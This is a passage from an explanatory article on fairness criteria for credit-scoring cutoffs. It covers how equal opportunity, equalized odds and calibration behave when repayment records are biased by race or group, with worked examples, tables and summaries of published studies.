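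Cutoffs chosen only for accuracy leave a gap between races too. Benger and Ligett converted each TransUnion score into the actual repayment rate for each race and approved everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. This amounts to a separate cutoff for each race on the original scores, and it is the most accurate rule if refusing someone who would repay is as bad as approving someone who wouldn't. Approved white borrowers repaid at 91% and approved Black borrowers at 79%. Among the people refused, 20% of white people and 13% of Black people would have repaid.

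Benger and Ligett then looked for the most accurate rule that gives both groups the same repayment rate among approved borrowers and the same share of refused applicants who would have repaid. Under this rule, 91% of approved borrowers in each group repay, and 23% of refused applicants in each group would have repaid. The share of correct decisions falls from 88.2% to 86.8%. The lender has to raise the cutoff for Black applicants and use a lottery for white applicants. Equalizing repayment among borrowers therefore makes it harder for Black applicants to get a loan, whereas equal opportunity makes it easier. A lender that reports a lower repayment rate for one group may have been too generous to that group or may have given its creditworthy members an equal chance.

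Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) show in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that a score can sometimes be calibrated within groups and still give equalized odds at a single cutoff, so equal error rates don't always require visibly different cutoffs. The developer first decides whom to approve so that error rates are equal, then gives all the approved people in a group their average repayment rate as a score, and all the refused people in the group theirs. A lender that sees only these scores will make the intended decisions if, in every group, the average for approved people is at least the break-even chance of repayment and the average for refused people is below it.

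In the example with base rates of 80% and 60%, this works for a lender that breaks even at 80%. It fails for one that breaks even at 82%, because the approved people in group B repay at a rate slightly below 82%. More informative data would raise the ROC curves and make the condition easier to meet. The method still loses accuracy, because it hides information that would lead a profit-seeking lender to decide differently. The same kind of averaging makes redlining compatible with calibration, though the purpose here is more benign.

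### Whether lenders would improve their predictions

If a score is already calibrated within groups, a lender that departs from the single break-even cutoff makes less accurate decisions. Critics of equal opportunity can fairly say that it requires lenders to refuse safer applicants in one group and accept riskier ones in another. Hardt and colleagues accept this drawback but argue that the lender should bear it because the lender can do something about it.

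A profit-maximizing lender refuses creditworthy people in a poorly scored group because it can't identify them. They can't fix the score, and if the group is small, the lender may decide that improving it isn't worth the expense. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve these people at the same rate as creditworthy people in other groups. Because it still can't pick them out, it also approves more people who default, and better prediction for the group would reduce those losses. With perfect prediction, equal opportunity would cost the lender nothing, but equal approval rates would still reduce its profit if the groups repaid at different rates.

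Equalized odds gives a stronger incentive. The group whose repayment the score predicts least accurately limits what the lender can do in every other group, so even a small group can reduce profits across the whole business. In the TransUnion case study, a lender could win back almost 20% of its potential profit under equalized odds, compared with about 7% under equal opportunity.

In the Philadelphia Fed's simulation, a lender that replaced logistic regression with XGBoost and also equalized true positive rates closed a gap of 7 percentage points in those rates, while its profit rose from just under 99% of the maximum to about 99.5%. It would have earned still more by adopting XGBoost and keeping the single cutoff. The gain from the better model therefore covered the cost of equalizing the rates, but the simulation doesn't show that equal opportunity would cause a lender to build a better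 model.

The incentive also depends on whether better information exists. Blattner and Nelson traced the accuracy gap in mortgage lending mostly to what credit files contain and to borrowers whose repayment is inherently harder to predict. A single lender can't do much about either, so it might instead protect its profits by advertising less in neighborhoods where its score works badly, or by raising the other group's cutoff.

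Hardt and colleagues advise lenders to improve their scores first by investing in better data, and to adjust cutoffs only when that is no longer an option. They also warn that equal error rates do not prove a lender is fair, since a test that uses only scores, groups and outcomes cannot show why the groups differ.

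## Scores trained on biased records and when cutoffs recover the right decisions

A lender that sets cutoffs by comparing scores with repayment needs accurate records of who repaid. Suppose the records for group B list some repayers as defaulters or leave some repayers out. A model trained on those records learns repayment chances that are too low for group B. A separate cutoff for group B can still restore the right decisions if the score ranks the group's members correctly and the lender can find where in that ranking to set the cutoff.

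### How biased records distort a score

Let *η* be a person's true chance of repaying, given everything in the application. Let *η̃* be the chance that a model learns from biased records when it has enough data to fit them exactly. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show that for several common kinds of bias the two are related by

*η̃* = (*Pη* + *Q*) / (*Rη* + *S*)

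where *P*, *Q*, *R* and *S* depend on the kind and amount of bias and are the same for everyone in a group.

Their main example combines missing people with false defaults. Let *k_R* and *k_D* be the shares of group B's repayers and defaulters who remain in the data, and let *f* be the share of the remaining repayers who have a false default. Among people with a true chance *η*, dividing the recorded repayers by everyone who remains gives

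*η̃* = (1 − *f*)*k_R* × *η* / (*k_R* × *η* + *k_D* × (1 − *η*))

The general formula also covers errors in both directions. If the records list a share *f* of repayers as defaulters and a share *h* of defaulters as repayers, the learned chance is (1 − *f* − *h*)*η* + *h*. The formula also covers training data from a period, such as a recession, when the group's overall repayment rate was different, as long as repayers and defaulters each had the same characteristics as they do now.

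A person with a higher true chance always gets a higher learned score if *S*, *R* + *S* and *PS* − *QR* are all positive. The first two are the values of the denominator at *η* = 0 and *η* = 1, so the denominator stays positive in between. The sign of *PS* − *QR* determines whether the learned score rises or falls as the true chance rises. Missing people and false defaults meet these conditions unless they leave the records with no repayers or no defaulters. Errors in both directions meet them if *f* + *h* is below 100%. At exactly 100%, everyone gets the same learned score and the records contain no information about who repays.

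When the learned score preserves the order of applicants, the lender can find the right cutoff on that score by using its break-even chance as *η* in the formula.

### Two cutoffs that undo a known bias

Suppose a lender breaks even at an 82% chance of repayment, and its records list 10% of group B's repayers as defaulters. The learned score is then 0.9 times the true chance, so the right cutoff for group B is 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738. If instead half of group B's repayers are missing from the records, which are otherwise correct, the right cutoff is 0.5 × 0.82 / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.18), or about 0.695.

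| True chance in group B | Learned score with 10% false defaults | Learned score with half of repayers missing |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.855 | 0.905 |
| 90% | 0.810 | 0.818 |
| 82% | 0.738 | 0.695 |
| 70% | 0.630 | 0.538 |
| 50% | 0.450 | 0.333 |

A lender that kept a cutoff of 0.82 for group B would in effect require a true chance of about 91% in the first case and 90% in the second.

False defaults also cap the learned score. If 10% of repayers in group B are falsely recorded as defaulting, nobody in the group can score above 0.9. If more than 18% are, the cap falls below 0.82, and a lender with a single cutoff of 0.82 refuses everyone in group B, including people who are certain to repay. Missing repayers don't cap the score, but they distort the middle of the range more.

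To calculate these cutoffs, the lender needs to know the size of the bias, which it has to learn from evidence outside the records. Suppose it assumes 10% false defaults and uses a cutoff of 0.738. If the real figure is 5%, it approves people whose true chance of repaying is as low as 78%. If the real figure is 20%, it approves only people whose true chance is at least 92%.

One shortcut is to assume that both groups repay at the same rate, so that any difference in the records is bias. The lender can then give group B's recorded repayers more weight in training until the two groups' recorded rates match. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, in their model, this restores the best decisions if group B's records have only missing repayers or only false defaults, but that it can fail if they have both missing people and false defaults. Suppose 100 of 400 people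 in group B would repay. The records omit 200 of the 300 defaulters and list 50 of the 100 repayers as defaulters. Of the 200 people left, 50 are recorded as repayers, so the recorded rate is still 25%. The lender therefore finds nothing to correct, even though half of the repayers have a false default.

A lender could also train only on group A's records. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments in which leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data became preferable even when fairly few labels were false. But this works only if the same facts predict repayment the same way in both groups.

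### Imposing equal opportunity on biased records

Blum and Stangl's main result is that a lender can sometimes recover the best decisions without estimating the bias. Among rules that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased records, the lender chooses the one that makes the fewest errors on those records. Under certain conditions, this rule also makes the fewest errors on the true outcomes. Requiring equal opportunity usually reduces accuracy, but here it improves accuracy by stopping the lender from fitting the errors in the records. The lender can apply such a rule by using a separate cutoff for each group.

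The method works because this kind of bias doesn't change true positive rates. Suppose group B has 160 repayers and a rule approves 120 of them, or 75%. If half of the repayers go missing at random, about 80 remain, and the rule approves about 60 of those, which is still 75%. Randomly recording repayers as defaulters has the same effect, because it also removes repayers from the count regardless of their scores. Sharma and Deshpande prove that this holds for any rule and any population. A lender that equalizes true positive rates on the biased records therefore equalizes the real ones too.

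Many rules satisfy equal opportunity, so the lender needs another criterion to find the best one. In Blum and Stangl's model, each group contains safe people, who repay with probability 1 − *δ*, and risky people, who repay with probability *δ*, where *δ* measures noise and is below one half. The lender's two possible mistakes are equally bad, so the best rule is to approve safe people and refuse risky ones. If enough of group B's repayers are missing from the records, though, recorded defaulters outnumber recorded repayers even among its safe members. A lender that only minimized recorded errors would then refuse everyone in group B. If it also had to satisfy equal opportunity, refusing everyone in group B would mean refusing everyone in group A, which is a bad choice if group A is large and its records are correct.

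Let *m* be group B's share of the population. The method recovers the best rule if

(1 − *m*)(1 − 2*δ*) + *m*((1 − *δ*)(1 − 2*f*)*k_R* − *δ* × *k_D*) > 0

and

(1 − *m*)(1 − 2*δ*) + *m*((1 − *δ*)*k_D* − *δ*(1 − 2*f*)*k_R*) > 0

The first inequality means that, across both groups combined, more safe people are recorded as repaying than as defaulting. If it fails, the lender does better on the records by refusing everyone. The second means that, again across both groups, more risky people are recorded as defaulting than as repaying. If it fails, the lender does better on the records by approving everyone. Sharma and Deshpande prove that the method recovers the best rule if and only if both inequalities hold.

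Suppose group B is 25% of the population, the noise is 45%, so 55% of safe people repay, 5% of group B's remaining repayers are falsely recorded as defaulting, and no defaulters are missing from the records. Of 8,000 safe people, 6,000 are in group A, where 3,300 repay and 2,700 default, a surplus of 600 repayers. The other 2,000 are in group B, where 1,100 repay and 900 default. The table shows what the records contain if 40% or 20% of group B's repayers remain.

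| Repayers remaining in group B | Recorded repayers, safe people in B | Recorded defaulters, safe people in B | Surplus of repayers, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 418 | 922 | 96 |
| 20% | 209 | 911 | −102 |

The second inequality holds easily in both cases. The lender therefore recovers the best rule when 40% of the repayers remain, but refuses everyone when only 20% remain. The dividing line is about 30%. Without equal opportunity, the lender would refuse all of group B once about a tenth of its repayers were missing.

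Blum and Stangl show that the method can withstand any amount of this kind of bias if group B is at most a quarter of the population and the noise is below one third, or if group B is at most a third of the population and the noise is below one quarter.

### How well the assumptions fit lending

The theorem assumes that a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval cost the same, so the best rule approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. A lender that breaks even at 82% would refuse even the safe people in the example above. But the same argument works with unequal costs if safe people repay often enough. Suppose safe people repay 90% of the time, risky people repay 10% of the time, a quarter of the population is in group B, and false defaults are the only fault in the records. A good loan earns $18 and a bad one loses $82. Safe people in group A then bring in $8 each on average,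 and each percentage point of false defaults lowers the apparent profit on a safe person in group B by $0.90. A lender that imposes equal opportunity recovers the best rule as long as fewer than about 36% of group B's repayers have a false default. Without equal opportunity, it would refuse everyone in group B once that share reached about 9%. If the two mistakes cost the same, equal opportunity would recover the best rule at any share below 100%.

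A bigger problem is that the model has no applicants near break-even. Any cutoff between the risky and safe applicants' chances of repaying gives the same decisions, so the lender can misplace its cutoff and still be right about everyone. Sharma and Deshpande let the chances vary from person to person but keep a gap between risky and safe applicants. Real applicants' chances of repaying cover the whole range, and many are close to break-even.

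Without the gap, equal opportunity spreads the effect of the bias over both groups but doesn't remove it. Suppose two groups are equally creditworthy, the score is equally informative about both, and a share *f* of group B's repayers have a false default. Applying the condition that Liu and colleagues derived for the most profitable equal-opportunity cutoffs to the biased records gives a true chance for the last person approved of

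*b* / (1 − *m* × *f*)

in both groups, where *b* is the break-even chance. With 10% false defaults and groups of equal size, both groups face a bar of about 86%. Without equal opportunity, the bar would be 82% for group A and 91% for group B. If group B is only a fifth of the population, the shared bar is about 84%, which is close to the right one. Equal opportunity can thus be a good approximate repair for a small group, at the expense of some creditworthy people in the large one.

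Sharma and Deshpande instead leave borderline cases undecided, for example by sending them to a human reviewer. They prove that equal opportunity can then recover the right decisions on everyone else, whatever the population looks like. The same inequalities still have to hold, and the ideal rule has to satisfy equal opportunity among the people it decides on. A lender with many applicants near break-even would have to review a lot of them by hand.

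The theorem also requires equal noise in both groups. Blattner and Nelson's mortgage study suggests that credit scores don't meet this condition. Suppose half of each group is safe, and the noise is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. The best rule then approves 90% of repayers in group A and 80% in group B. This rule violates equal opportunity even when the records are perfect, so a lender that imposes equal opportunity can't recover it.

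Finally, the theorem assumes unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested how much data a lender might need. They simulated a 20% minority with 40% noise, deleted some of its positive cases, and trained a seven-parameter model under equalized odds. This constraint has the same recovery conditions as equal opportunity when the only fault in the data is missing repayers. With 300 training examples, the model agreed with the best rule on 84% of test cases on average. Agreement rose to 94% with 3,000 examples and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, a model trained without a fairness constraint was closer to the best rule than the constrained model when 20% or fewer of the minority's positive cases had been deleted. Using separate cutoffs instead of training under the constraint gave very similar results.

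### When the groups really repay at different rates

The most important assumption is that the best rule would approve the same share of each group. With equal noise, this means the groups have equal base rates. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that this may be unrealistic in some settings, but point to evidence that groups with very different arrest rates commit some crimes at similar rates. In the 2003 TransUnion data, the recorded repayment rates are 76% for white people and 34% for Black people. The true gap may be smaller than the recorded one, but differences in wealth and job security make it unlikely that the true rates are equal.

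Suppose 80% of group A and 50% of group B are safe, and the rest are risky. Safe people repay at 60% and risky people at 40%. If approving a defaulter is as bad as rejecting a repayer, the best rule approves all the safe people and none of the risky ones. This rule approves 86% of repayers in group A but only 60% in group B, because a larger share of group B's repayers are risky people who happened to repay. Equal opportunity requires these two rates to match. If group A is four times as large as group B, a lender that imposes equal opportunity will raise group B's rate to 86% too. Even with perfect records, it has to approve all the safe people in group B and about 64% of the risky ones, whom it should reject.

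Akpinar and colleagues simulated groups with these same shares after deleting 40% of the minority's positive cases. Under equalized odds, the model agreed with the best rule on only 42% of minority cases, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

*Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) reaches a more general conclusion about training data in which some groups are over- or underrepresented. If the best rule doesn't satisfy a fairness constraint, imposing that constraint can't recover the rule. Even if the best rule does satisfy the constraint, imposing the constraint on biased data can make decisions worse.

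A lender may not be able to tell whether a constraint has helped, because its test data have the same bias as its training data. Maity and colleagues trained models on COMPAS data with and without a strict equalized odds constraint, then tested them on a version of the data in which every group was equally represented. The constrained model was more accurate on the balanced data (65.2% against 63.4%) but less accurate on the original data (66.0% against 66.8%). Someone who had only the original data would probably have rejected the constrained model. Akpinar and colleagues show the opposite mistake, in which a correction seems to raise accuracy on biased data but barely changes accuracy on the true outcomes.

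### Which fairness rules withstand which errors

Equalized odds is more sensitive to biased records than equal opportunity because it also uses the records of defaulters. Suppose group B has 160 repayers and 40 defaulters, but the records list 16 of the repayers as defaulters, while group A's records have no false defaults. A rule that predicted perfectly would approve all 160 repayers in group B, including those 16. According to the records, it would approve 16 of 56 defaulters in group B (29%) and none in group A, so it would violate equalized odds. Repayers missing from the records don't cause this problem, because their absence doesn't change the defaulters' records.

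Equal approval rates have a different weakness, which appears when the training data omits people who would repay. Suppose half of each group would repay, but half of group B's repayers are missing from the data. A perfect rule approves 50% of group A but only a third of the people left in group B's records, so Blum and Stangl conclude that equal approval rates can't recover it. Sharma and Deshpande give conditions under which equal approval rates do recover the best rule, and this example meets them. The two results seem to differ because they measure approval rates over different sets of people. A lender can avoid the problem by measuring approval rates among its actual applicants instead of the people left in its training data.

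False defaults remove nobody from the data, so they don't change the share of people that a rule approves. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) prove that equal approval rates are robust to this error, in the sense that cutoffs that equalize approval rates on the biased records also equalize them in reality. Blum and Stangl, however, call equal approval rates inadequate against false defaults as well.

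The table shows which criteria withstand four kinds of error in this sense, with group B as the disadvantaged group. The first row follows from Blum and Stangl's analysis and the others from Liao and Naghizadeh's. Equalized odds withstands an error only if the last two columns are both "yes".

| Error in the data | Equal approval rates | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
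| Repayers in group B missing at random | No, if measured on the records | Yes | Yes |
| Repayers in group B listed as defaulters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Defaulters in group A listed as repayers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scores too low for repayers in group B | No | No | Yes |

A criterion fails when errors in the records put the wrong people into the set it counts or change their scores. For example, if the records list some of group A's defaulters, chosen at random, as repayers, group A's true positive rate looks lower than it is, because defaulters tend to have low scores. The false positive rate is unaffected, because the people still recorded as defaulters are a random sample of the group's defaulters.

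Cutoffs can treat both groups equally by the chosen measure and still be wrong. Liao and Naghizadeh use continuous scores, without Blum and Stangl's convenient gap. They prove that when group B's records contain false defaults, the cutoffs for both groups under equal opportunity or equal approval rates are at least as high as they should be. The lender is too strict with both groups and loses profit.

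They tested this on the 2003 TransUnion scores of Black borrowers (12% of the sample) and white borrowers (88%). They took the recorded repayment rates as the truth, then reduced Black borrowers' repayment chances in the training data by up to half. They assumed that a default costs ten times what a good loan earns, so a loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is about 91%.

A lender that only sought profit stopped lending to Black borrowers altogether even when the bias was fairly small, because the bias limits how high their learned scores can be. Once the records understate repayment by 10%, no Black borrower can have a learned chance of repayment above 90%. The lender kept lending to Black borrowers under every fairness criterion tested. Equal opportunity and equal approval rates continued to hold on the true data, while the gap in false positive rates grew from under 1 percentage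 point to about 4. The cutoffs rose for both races, but less under equal opportunity than under equal approval rates. With very biased data, a lender that equalized false positive rates could earn more than one that only sought profit, because it still made profitable loans to Black borrowers.

Equalized odds also seemed to hold up in this experiment, but not in others. In German credit data, Liao and Naghizadeh relabeled some creditworthy people under 30 as bad risks. As they relabeled more people, the gap in false positive rates grew almost three times as fast as the gap in true positive rates. In American census data on income, they relabeled some low-earning men as high earners. When the model had to equalize true positive rates, each additional 10% of low-earning men they relabeled widened the gap in those rates between men and women by about 5 percentage points. A model that had to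 equalize approval rates was hardly affected.

The TransUnion experiment adds a known bias to records that may already be biased, as Liao and Naghizadeh acknowledge. It therefore shows how the criteria respond to further errors, but not how far the original cutoffs were from the right ones.

### Errors that depend on the borrower

All these repairs assume that false defaults and missing records occur at random among a group's repayers. If some repayers are more likely than others to have a false default, the learned score can rank people within the group in the wrong order.

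Suppose some members of group B borrowed from a careless creditor that reports 20% of its repayers as defaulters, and the model can recognize these borrowers from other facts in their files. One of them has a 90% chance of repaying and gets a learned score of 0.72. Another member of group B has correct records and a 78% chance of repaying, and gets 0.78. A lender that breaks even at an 82% chance of repayment should approve the first person and refuse the second, but any cutoff that approves the first also approves the second. The scores would have ranked the two correctly if the creditor had reported fewer than about 13% of its repayers as defaulters.

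Enforcing equal opportunity on the records doesn't help either, because the recorded repayers are no longer a random sample of the real ones. Suppose group B has 160 repayers, half with high scores and half with low scores, and the lender approves only those with high scores. The true positive rate is 50%. If the records list half of the low-scoring repayers as defaulters, the lender counts 80 approvals among 120 recorded repayers and calculates a rate of 67%. It could conclude that group B has a higher true positive rate than group A and raise group B's cutoff.

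*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a simulation of biased records in which, compared with how they treated men, bank clerks were stricter about late payments from women with low salaries and more lenient toward women with high salaries. Separate cutoffs for men and women equalized approval rates but did little to improve other measures of fairness, and attempts to equalize error rates failed because they relied on the biased records. In a version where the clerks were equally strict with all women, cutoffs that equalized approval rates removed every gap between the groups. Leaving gender out of the model removed the gaps in both versions, but only because the simulated men and women actually repaid at the same rate and had the same mix of salaries.

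A lender that knew which borrowers had used the careless creditor could give them a separate cutoff of 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.656. But it would have to know that the creditor's reports were wrong, and a false default looks the same as a real one in the credit files.

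## Scores that match the records when the records measure groups unevenly

A lender can correct for false defaults if it knows how common they are, but suppose it doesn't know they exist. It trains its score on records that list 10% of group B's repayers as defaulters, then checks the score against the same records. Among people with a score of 0.82, the records show 82 repayments per 100 loans in both groups. The score passes the check, so the lender uses a single cutoff of 0.82, the chance of repayment at which it breaks even on a loan.

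About 91 of those 100 people in group B actually repaid, but the files list nine of them as defaulters. The lender therefore requires a 91% chance of repayment from group B and 82% from group A. If group B has 100 applicants at each percentage point of true repayment chance, the lender refuses about 910 people whose loans would have earned an average of $4.56 each, or about $4,150 in total.

The usual procedure for setting separate cutoffs puts each group's cutoff at the score where its repayment rate reaches 82%. In these files that score is 0.82 for both groups, so both get the same cutoff and the bias goes uncorrected. More data would only make the lender more confident in this wrong result.

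A better score would not help either. Suppose the lender bought one that gave everyone's true chance of repaying. For group B borrowers who scored 0.82, the records would show only 74 repayments per 100 loans. The lender would conclude that the new score overrates group B, raise the group's cutoff to 0.91, and refuse the same people as before.

### Equal calibration to unequal records

Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, study scores with group sufficiency, which means that people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. (This is slightly weaker than calibration within groups, because the shared rate need not equal the predicted rate.) They prove that if the records contain errors at different rates in different groups, a score that has this property according to the records generally lacks it in reality.

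For loans, the formula linking true and recorded chances shows why. Let *r* be a group's recorded repayment rate at a given score, and let *f* and *h* again be the shares of its repayers and defaulters whom the records list wrongly. The true repayment rate is then

*p* = (*r* − *h*) / (1 − *f* − *h*)

If two groups have the same *r* but different error rates, they usually have different values of *p*. In the running example, *r* is 82% and *h* is zero in both groups. But *f* is zero in group A and 10% in group B, so *p* is 82% in group A and 91% in group B.

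The proof assumes that errors may depend on a person's group and true outcome, but on nothing else in the file. It also assumes that the records contain some information about the true outcome in every group, which for loans means that *f* + *h* is not exactly 100%.

There are two exceptions. If the error rates are the same in every group, a score that is equally calibrated to the records is also equally calibrated to the truth. With 10% false defaults in both groups, for example, a single cutoff is right, though it should be 0.738 instead of 0.82. The other exception is when errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 100 people in group B have a score of 0.8, and 80 of them repay. If the records list 10% of the repayers as defaulters and 40% of the defaulters as repayers, eight people are misclassified each way, and the recorded rate is still 80%. But with these error rates the errors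 cancel only at a score of 0.8, so this exception applies only if almost everyone has that score.

Zhang and colleagues also propose training the model with a penalty that grows the more a person's group reveals about the true outcome once the score is known. To test this, they corrupted some of one sex's records in census data on income, then compared each sex's true outcomes with those of everyone who had the same score. The average gap was 2.9 percentage points with ordinary training. The penalty reduced it to 1.6, close to the 1.3 of a model trained on clean data, without lowering accuracy.

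In that experiment, though, the researchers gave the method the true error rates and used clean records to choose among versions of the model. A lender has neither the true rates nor clean records, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates cannot, in general, be estimated without further information or assumptions.

### Two explanations that fit the same data

Hardt and colleagues prove a related limit that applies even when the outcomes are correct. No test that uses only scores, groups and outcomes can show whether a score penalizes people for their group or measures something that differs between groups. Their proof uses two scenarios that produce identical data.

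In the activity scenario, a lender knows each applicant's past financial activity and home language. Activity depends on whether the applicant is a repayer and is otherwise unrelated to group. Language reveals the applicant's group but nothing more about repayment. Because the groups repay at different rates, the most accurate score uses both, so two applicants with the same activity get different scores if they belong to different groups.

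In the wealth scenario, one group is richer than the other, and the lender knows only how wealthy each applicant is. Wealth alone determines the chance of repaying, regardless of group, so it is the most accurate score.

To make the data match, Hardt and colleagues give each member of group A a value of +1 and each member of group B a value of −1. The groups are equally large, and 88% of group A and 12% of group B repay. Activity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on +1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters. The best score *s* is activity plus the group value, and a person with that score repays with probability

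1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*s*))

In the wealth scenario, wealth has the same distribution in each group as this score, and the same formula turns wealth into a chance of repaying.

A lender that breaks even at 82% approves everyone with a score of at least 0.76. In the activity scenario, the lender therefore requires an activity level of at least −0.24 from group A and at least 1.76 from group B. In the wealth scenario, it requires wealth of at least 0.76 from everyone. A spreadsheet of scores, groups and outcomes looks the same in both scenarios, though many people would call the first policy profiling and the second fair. In both, the score is calibrated within groups and violates equalized odds.

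The lender could achieve equalized odds in either scenario by setting group B's cutoff two points below group A's. In the activity scenario, this removes the penalty for belonging to group B. In the wealth scenario, the lender gives loans to people in group B who are poorer and less likely to repay than some of the people it refuses in group A. Even a lender with data on activity, language and wealth couldn't tell from the numbers alone which scenario it was in, because wealth could equal activity plus the group value for every applicant. It would have to know what the facts mean and which of them affect repayment.

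Biased records make the data more ambiguous. If the files show 72 repayments among 100 people in group B, 72 people may have repaid, or 80 may have repaid and the files are wrong about eight of them. Hardt and colleagues warn that the recorded outcome may be unreliable or biased, and that choosing a good outcome to measure requires knowledge of the field.

### How credit records could be uneven

Recorded defaults can mislead a lender in two ways. In *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2025) distinguish data that measure the right thing badly for one group from data that measure the wrong thing. Pulse oximeter readings are an example of the first, because they overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin. Medical spending is an example of the second if a hospital wants to know how sick people are, because some sick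 people get little care.

A default recorded by mistake is a measurement error that someone can find by checking the payments. When a borrower defaults because the loan was unfairly expensive, the record is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the borrower would have repaid on the terms that others got.

**Higher interest for the same risk.** The clearest example is car loans, where dealers who arrange the loan can add a markup that the buyer doesn't see. The Chicago Fed explains that this can leave borrowers with similar credit profiles paying different rates. In *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market*, Butler, Mayer and Weston (2023) found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid interest rates 0.7 percentage points higher than others, even though they defaulted less, other things equal. Butler and colleagues also found that a federal policy of enforcement against discrimination, in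 force from 2013 to 2018, reduced the unexplained differences in rates by 60%. If expensive loans cause defaults, the bias in a lender's records may depend on which years the records cover.

It is less clear that the higher rates cause many defaults. On a five-year loan of $25,000 at about 7%, an extra 0.7 points adds only about $8 a month. Minority borrowers' lower default rate suggests that any such effect was small in this market. The Federal Reserve Board's results also suggest that any effect is small, since they barely changed when the Board adjusted for the terms of new loans.

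If costly terms do cause defaults, the right cutoff depends on what the lender will charge. Suppose people with a certain score have a 91% chance of repaying at the standard rate but only an 82% chance at a marked-up rate, and the records come mostly from marked-up loans. A lender that offers the standard rate should assume a 91% chance of repayment, even though the records show a lower rate. A lender that adds the markup faces an 82% chance, which it could raise to 91% by dropping the markup.

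When a bill goes unpaid, the creditor may pass it to a debt collector, who may report it to a credit bureau. According to *Market Snapshot*, a report by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, such an entry describes an "allegedly" unpaid bill, can generally stay on a credit report for up to seven years, and is used to calculate credit scores.

Whether the entry appears depends partly on the collector. Between early 2018 and early 2022, the number of collection entries on American credit reports fell from 261 million to 175 million, according to the law firm Orrick's (2023) summary of the bureau's findings. Entries for medical bills fell by 37%, and the CFPB's *Debt collectors re-evaluate medical debt furnishing in light of data integrity issues* attributes this decline partly to collectors moving away from reporting them. Some collectors told the bureau they had stopped reporting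 because they worried about the quality of their data and their ability to handle disputes, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *New CFPB report and blog post look at third party debt collections* (2023). An unpaid hospital bill that counted as a default in 2018 could therefore be missing from the records if it occurred in 2022.

Bureaus also generally learn about medical and telecommunications bills only when they go to collections, not when people pay them on time, as RegReport's *More than a quarter of consumers with credit reports* (2019) notes. Someone who pays nine hospital bills and disputes the tenth can end up with a negative entry for the tenth and no record of the nine payments.

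These practices could affect groups differently. *Racial Disparities in Consumer Debt Collection* (2022), a fact sheet from the consumer advocacy group NCLC, cites Urban Institute figures showing that 42% of borrowers in mostly non-white areas had a debt in collections, compared with 26% in mostly white areas. But that gap could reflect more unpaid bills. *Racial Disparities in Debt Collection* (LaVoice and Vamossy, 2019) comes closer to isolating the collectors' behavior because it accounts for credit scores and other credit characteristics. After that adjustment, Black and Hispanic borrowers were still 39% more likely than white borrowers to have a court judgment against them for a debt.

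The gap could still reflect differences in borrowers' wealth more than differences in how collectors treat them. State-level measures of racial discrimination did not explain it, and LaVoice and Vamossy estimate that closing the racial wealth gap could shrink it significantly. A person without savings may be unable to settle a debt before it reaches court. The Federal Reserve Board's result for Black borrowers barely changed without medical and utility bills, which also suggests that uneven reporting of those bills has little effect on the comparison between groups.

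**Unreported rent payments.** Toh explains that most rent payments never reach a credit bureau, historically because rent doesn't count as a debt. The omission affects groups unevenly. In the survey reported in the Federal Reserve's *Housing* (2026), 43% of Black adults and 41% of Hispanic adults rented, compared with 20% of white adults.

Missing rent records hide missed payments as well as the on-time payments that would count in reliable tenants' favor. In the same survey, 23% of renters had been behind on their rent at some point in the past year. A homeowner who falls 90 days behind on a mortgage has a default on file, but a tenant who falls equally far behind on rent may not, unless the landlord sends the debt to a collector. The records could therefore make a group with many renters look safer than it is, the opposite of the bias in the running example.

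None of these studies measures how many people in each group have a default on file even though they repaid, or would have repaid on equal terms. The studies give reasons to suspect that the records are uneven, but the causes would skew the records in different directions, and a lender can't use them to set a cutoff.

### Checking the records against something else

The most direct solution is to check a sample of recorded defaults against bank statements, creditors' ledgers or the borrowers' own receipts. The sample may not need to be large. Suppose 80% of group B really repay and the files list 10% of those repayers as defaulters. Then 28% of the group has a recorded default, and two in seven of those defaults are false. If the lender checked 200 of them at random, it would find about 57 mistakes. It could then conclude with 95% confidence that between 8% and 12% of group B's repayers have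 a false default, and that the group's cutoff should be between about 0.72 and 0.75, a range that includes the correct cutoff of 0.738.

The lender would have to check group A's records too. It should also compare error rates at high and low scores, because false defaults concentrated among certain borrowers can cause the score to rank people in the wrong order, which no cutoff can fix.

Software might help choose which records to check. Li and colleagues developed a method for finding probable errors that allows error rates to differ between groups. In tests on posts labeled as hate speech or not, it found more of the errors than existing methods did. They chose that subject partly because few datasets include ordinary labels, more reliable labels and people's groups together. In lending, such a method might flag a default by someone whose file otherwise looks very safe. But such people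 do sometimes default, so the lender would still have to check the record.

False defaults limit how high recorded repayment rates can go, which gives lenders another clue. A lender has reason to be suspicious if the highest recorded rate is 90% in group B and 99% in group A. Zhang and colleagues mention methods that estimate error rates from anchor points, which are people whose true outcome is nearly certain. These methods assume that every group includes such people, but perhaps nobody in group B is that safe.

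A lender can also use its own accounts as a second measure of the outcome, since they show which of its customers paid even if the bureau's files are wrong. If it charges everyone the same rate, those accounts also come closer to showing who repays on equal terms. Surveys offer a rougher check. The CFPB (2025) compared a database of rent payments with a Census Bureau survey that asked tenants whether they were behind, and found similar shares of people up to date in both. Making this comparison separately for each group would show whether the records exaggerate one group's missed payments, as long as both groups answer equally honestly.

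### How much error would change the decision

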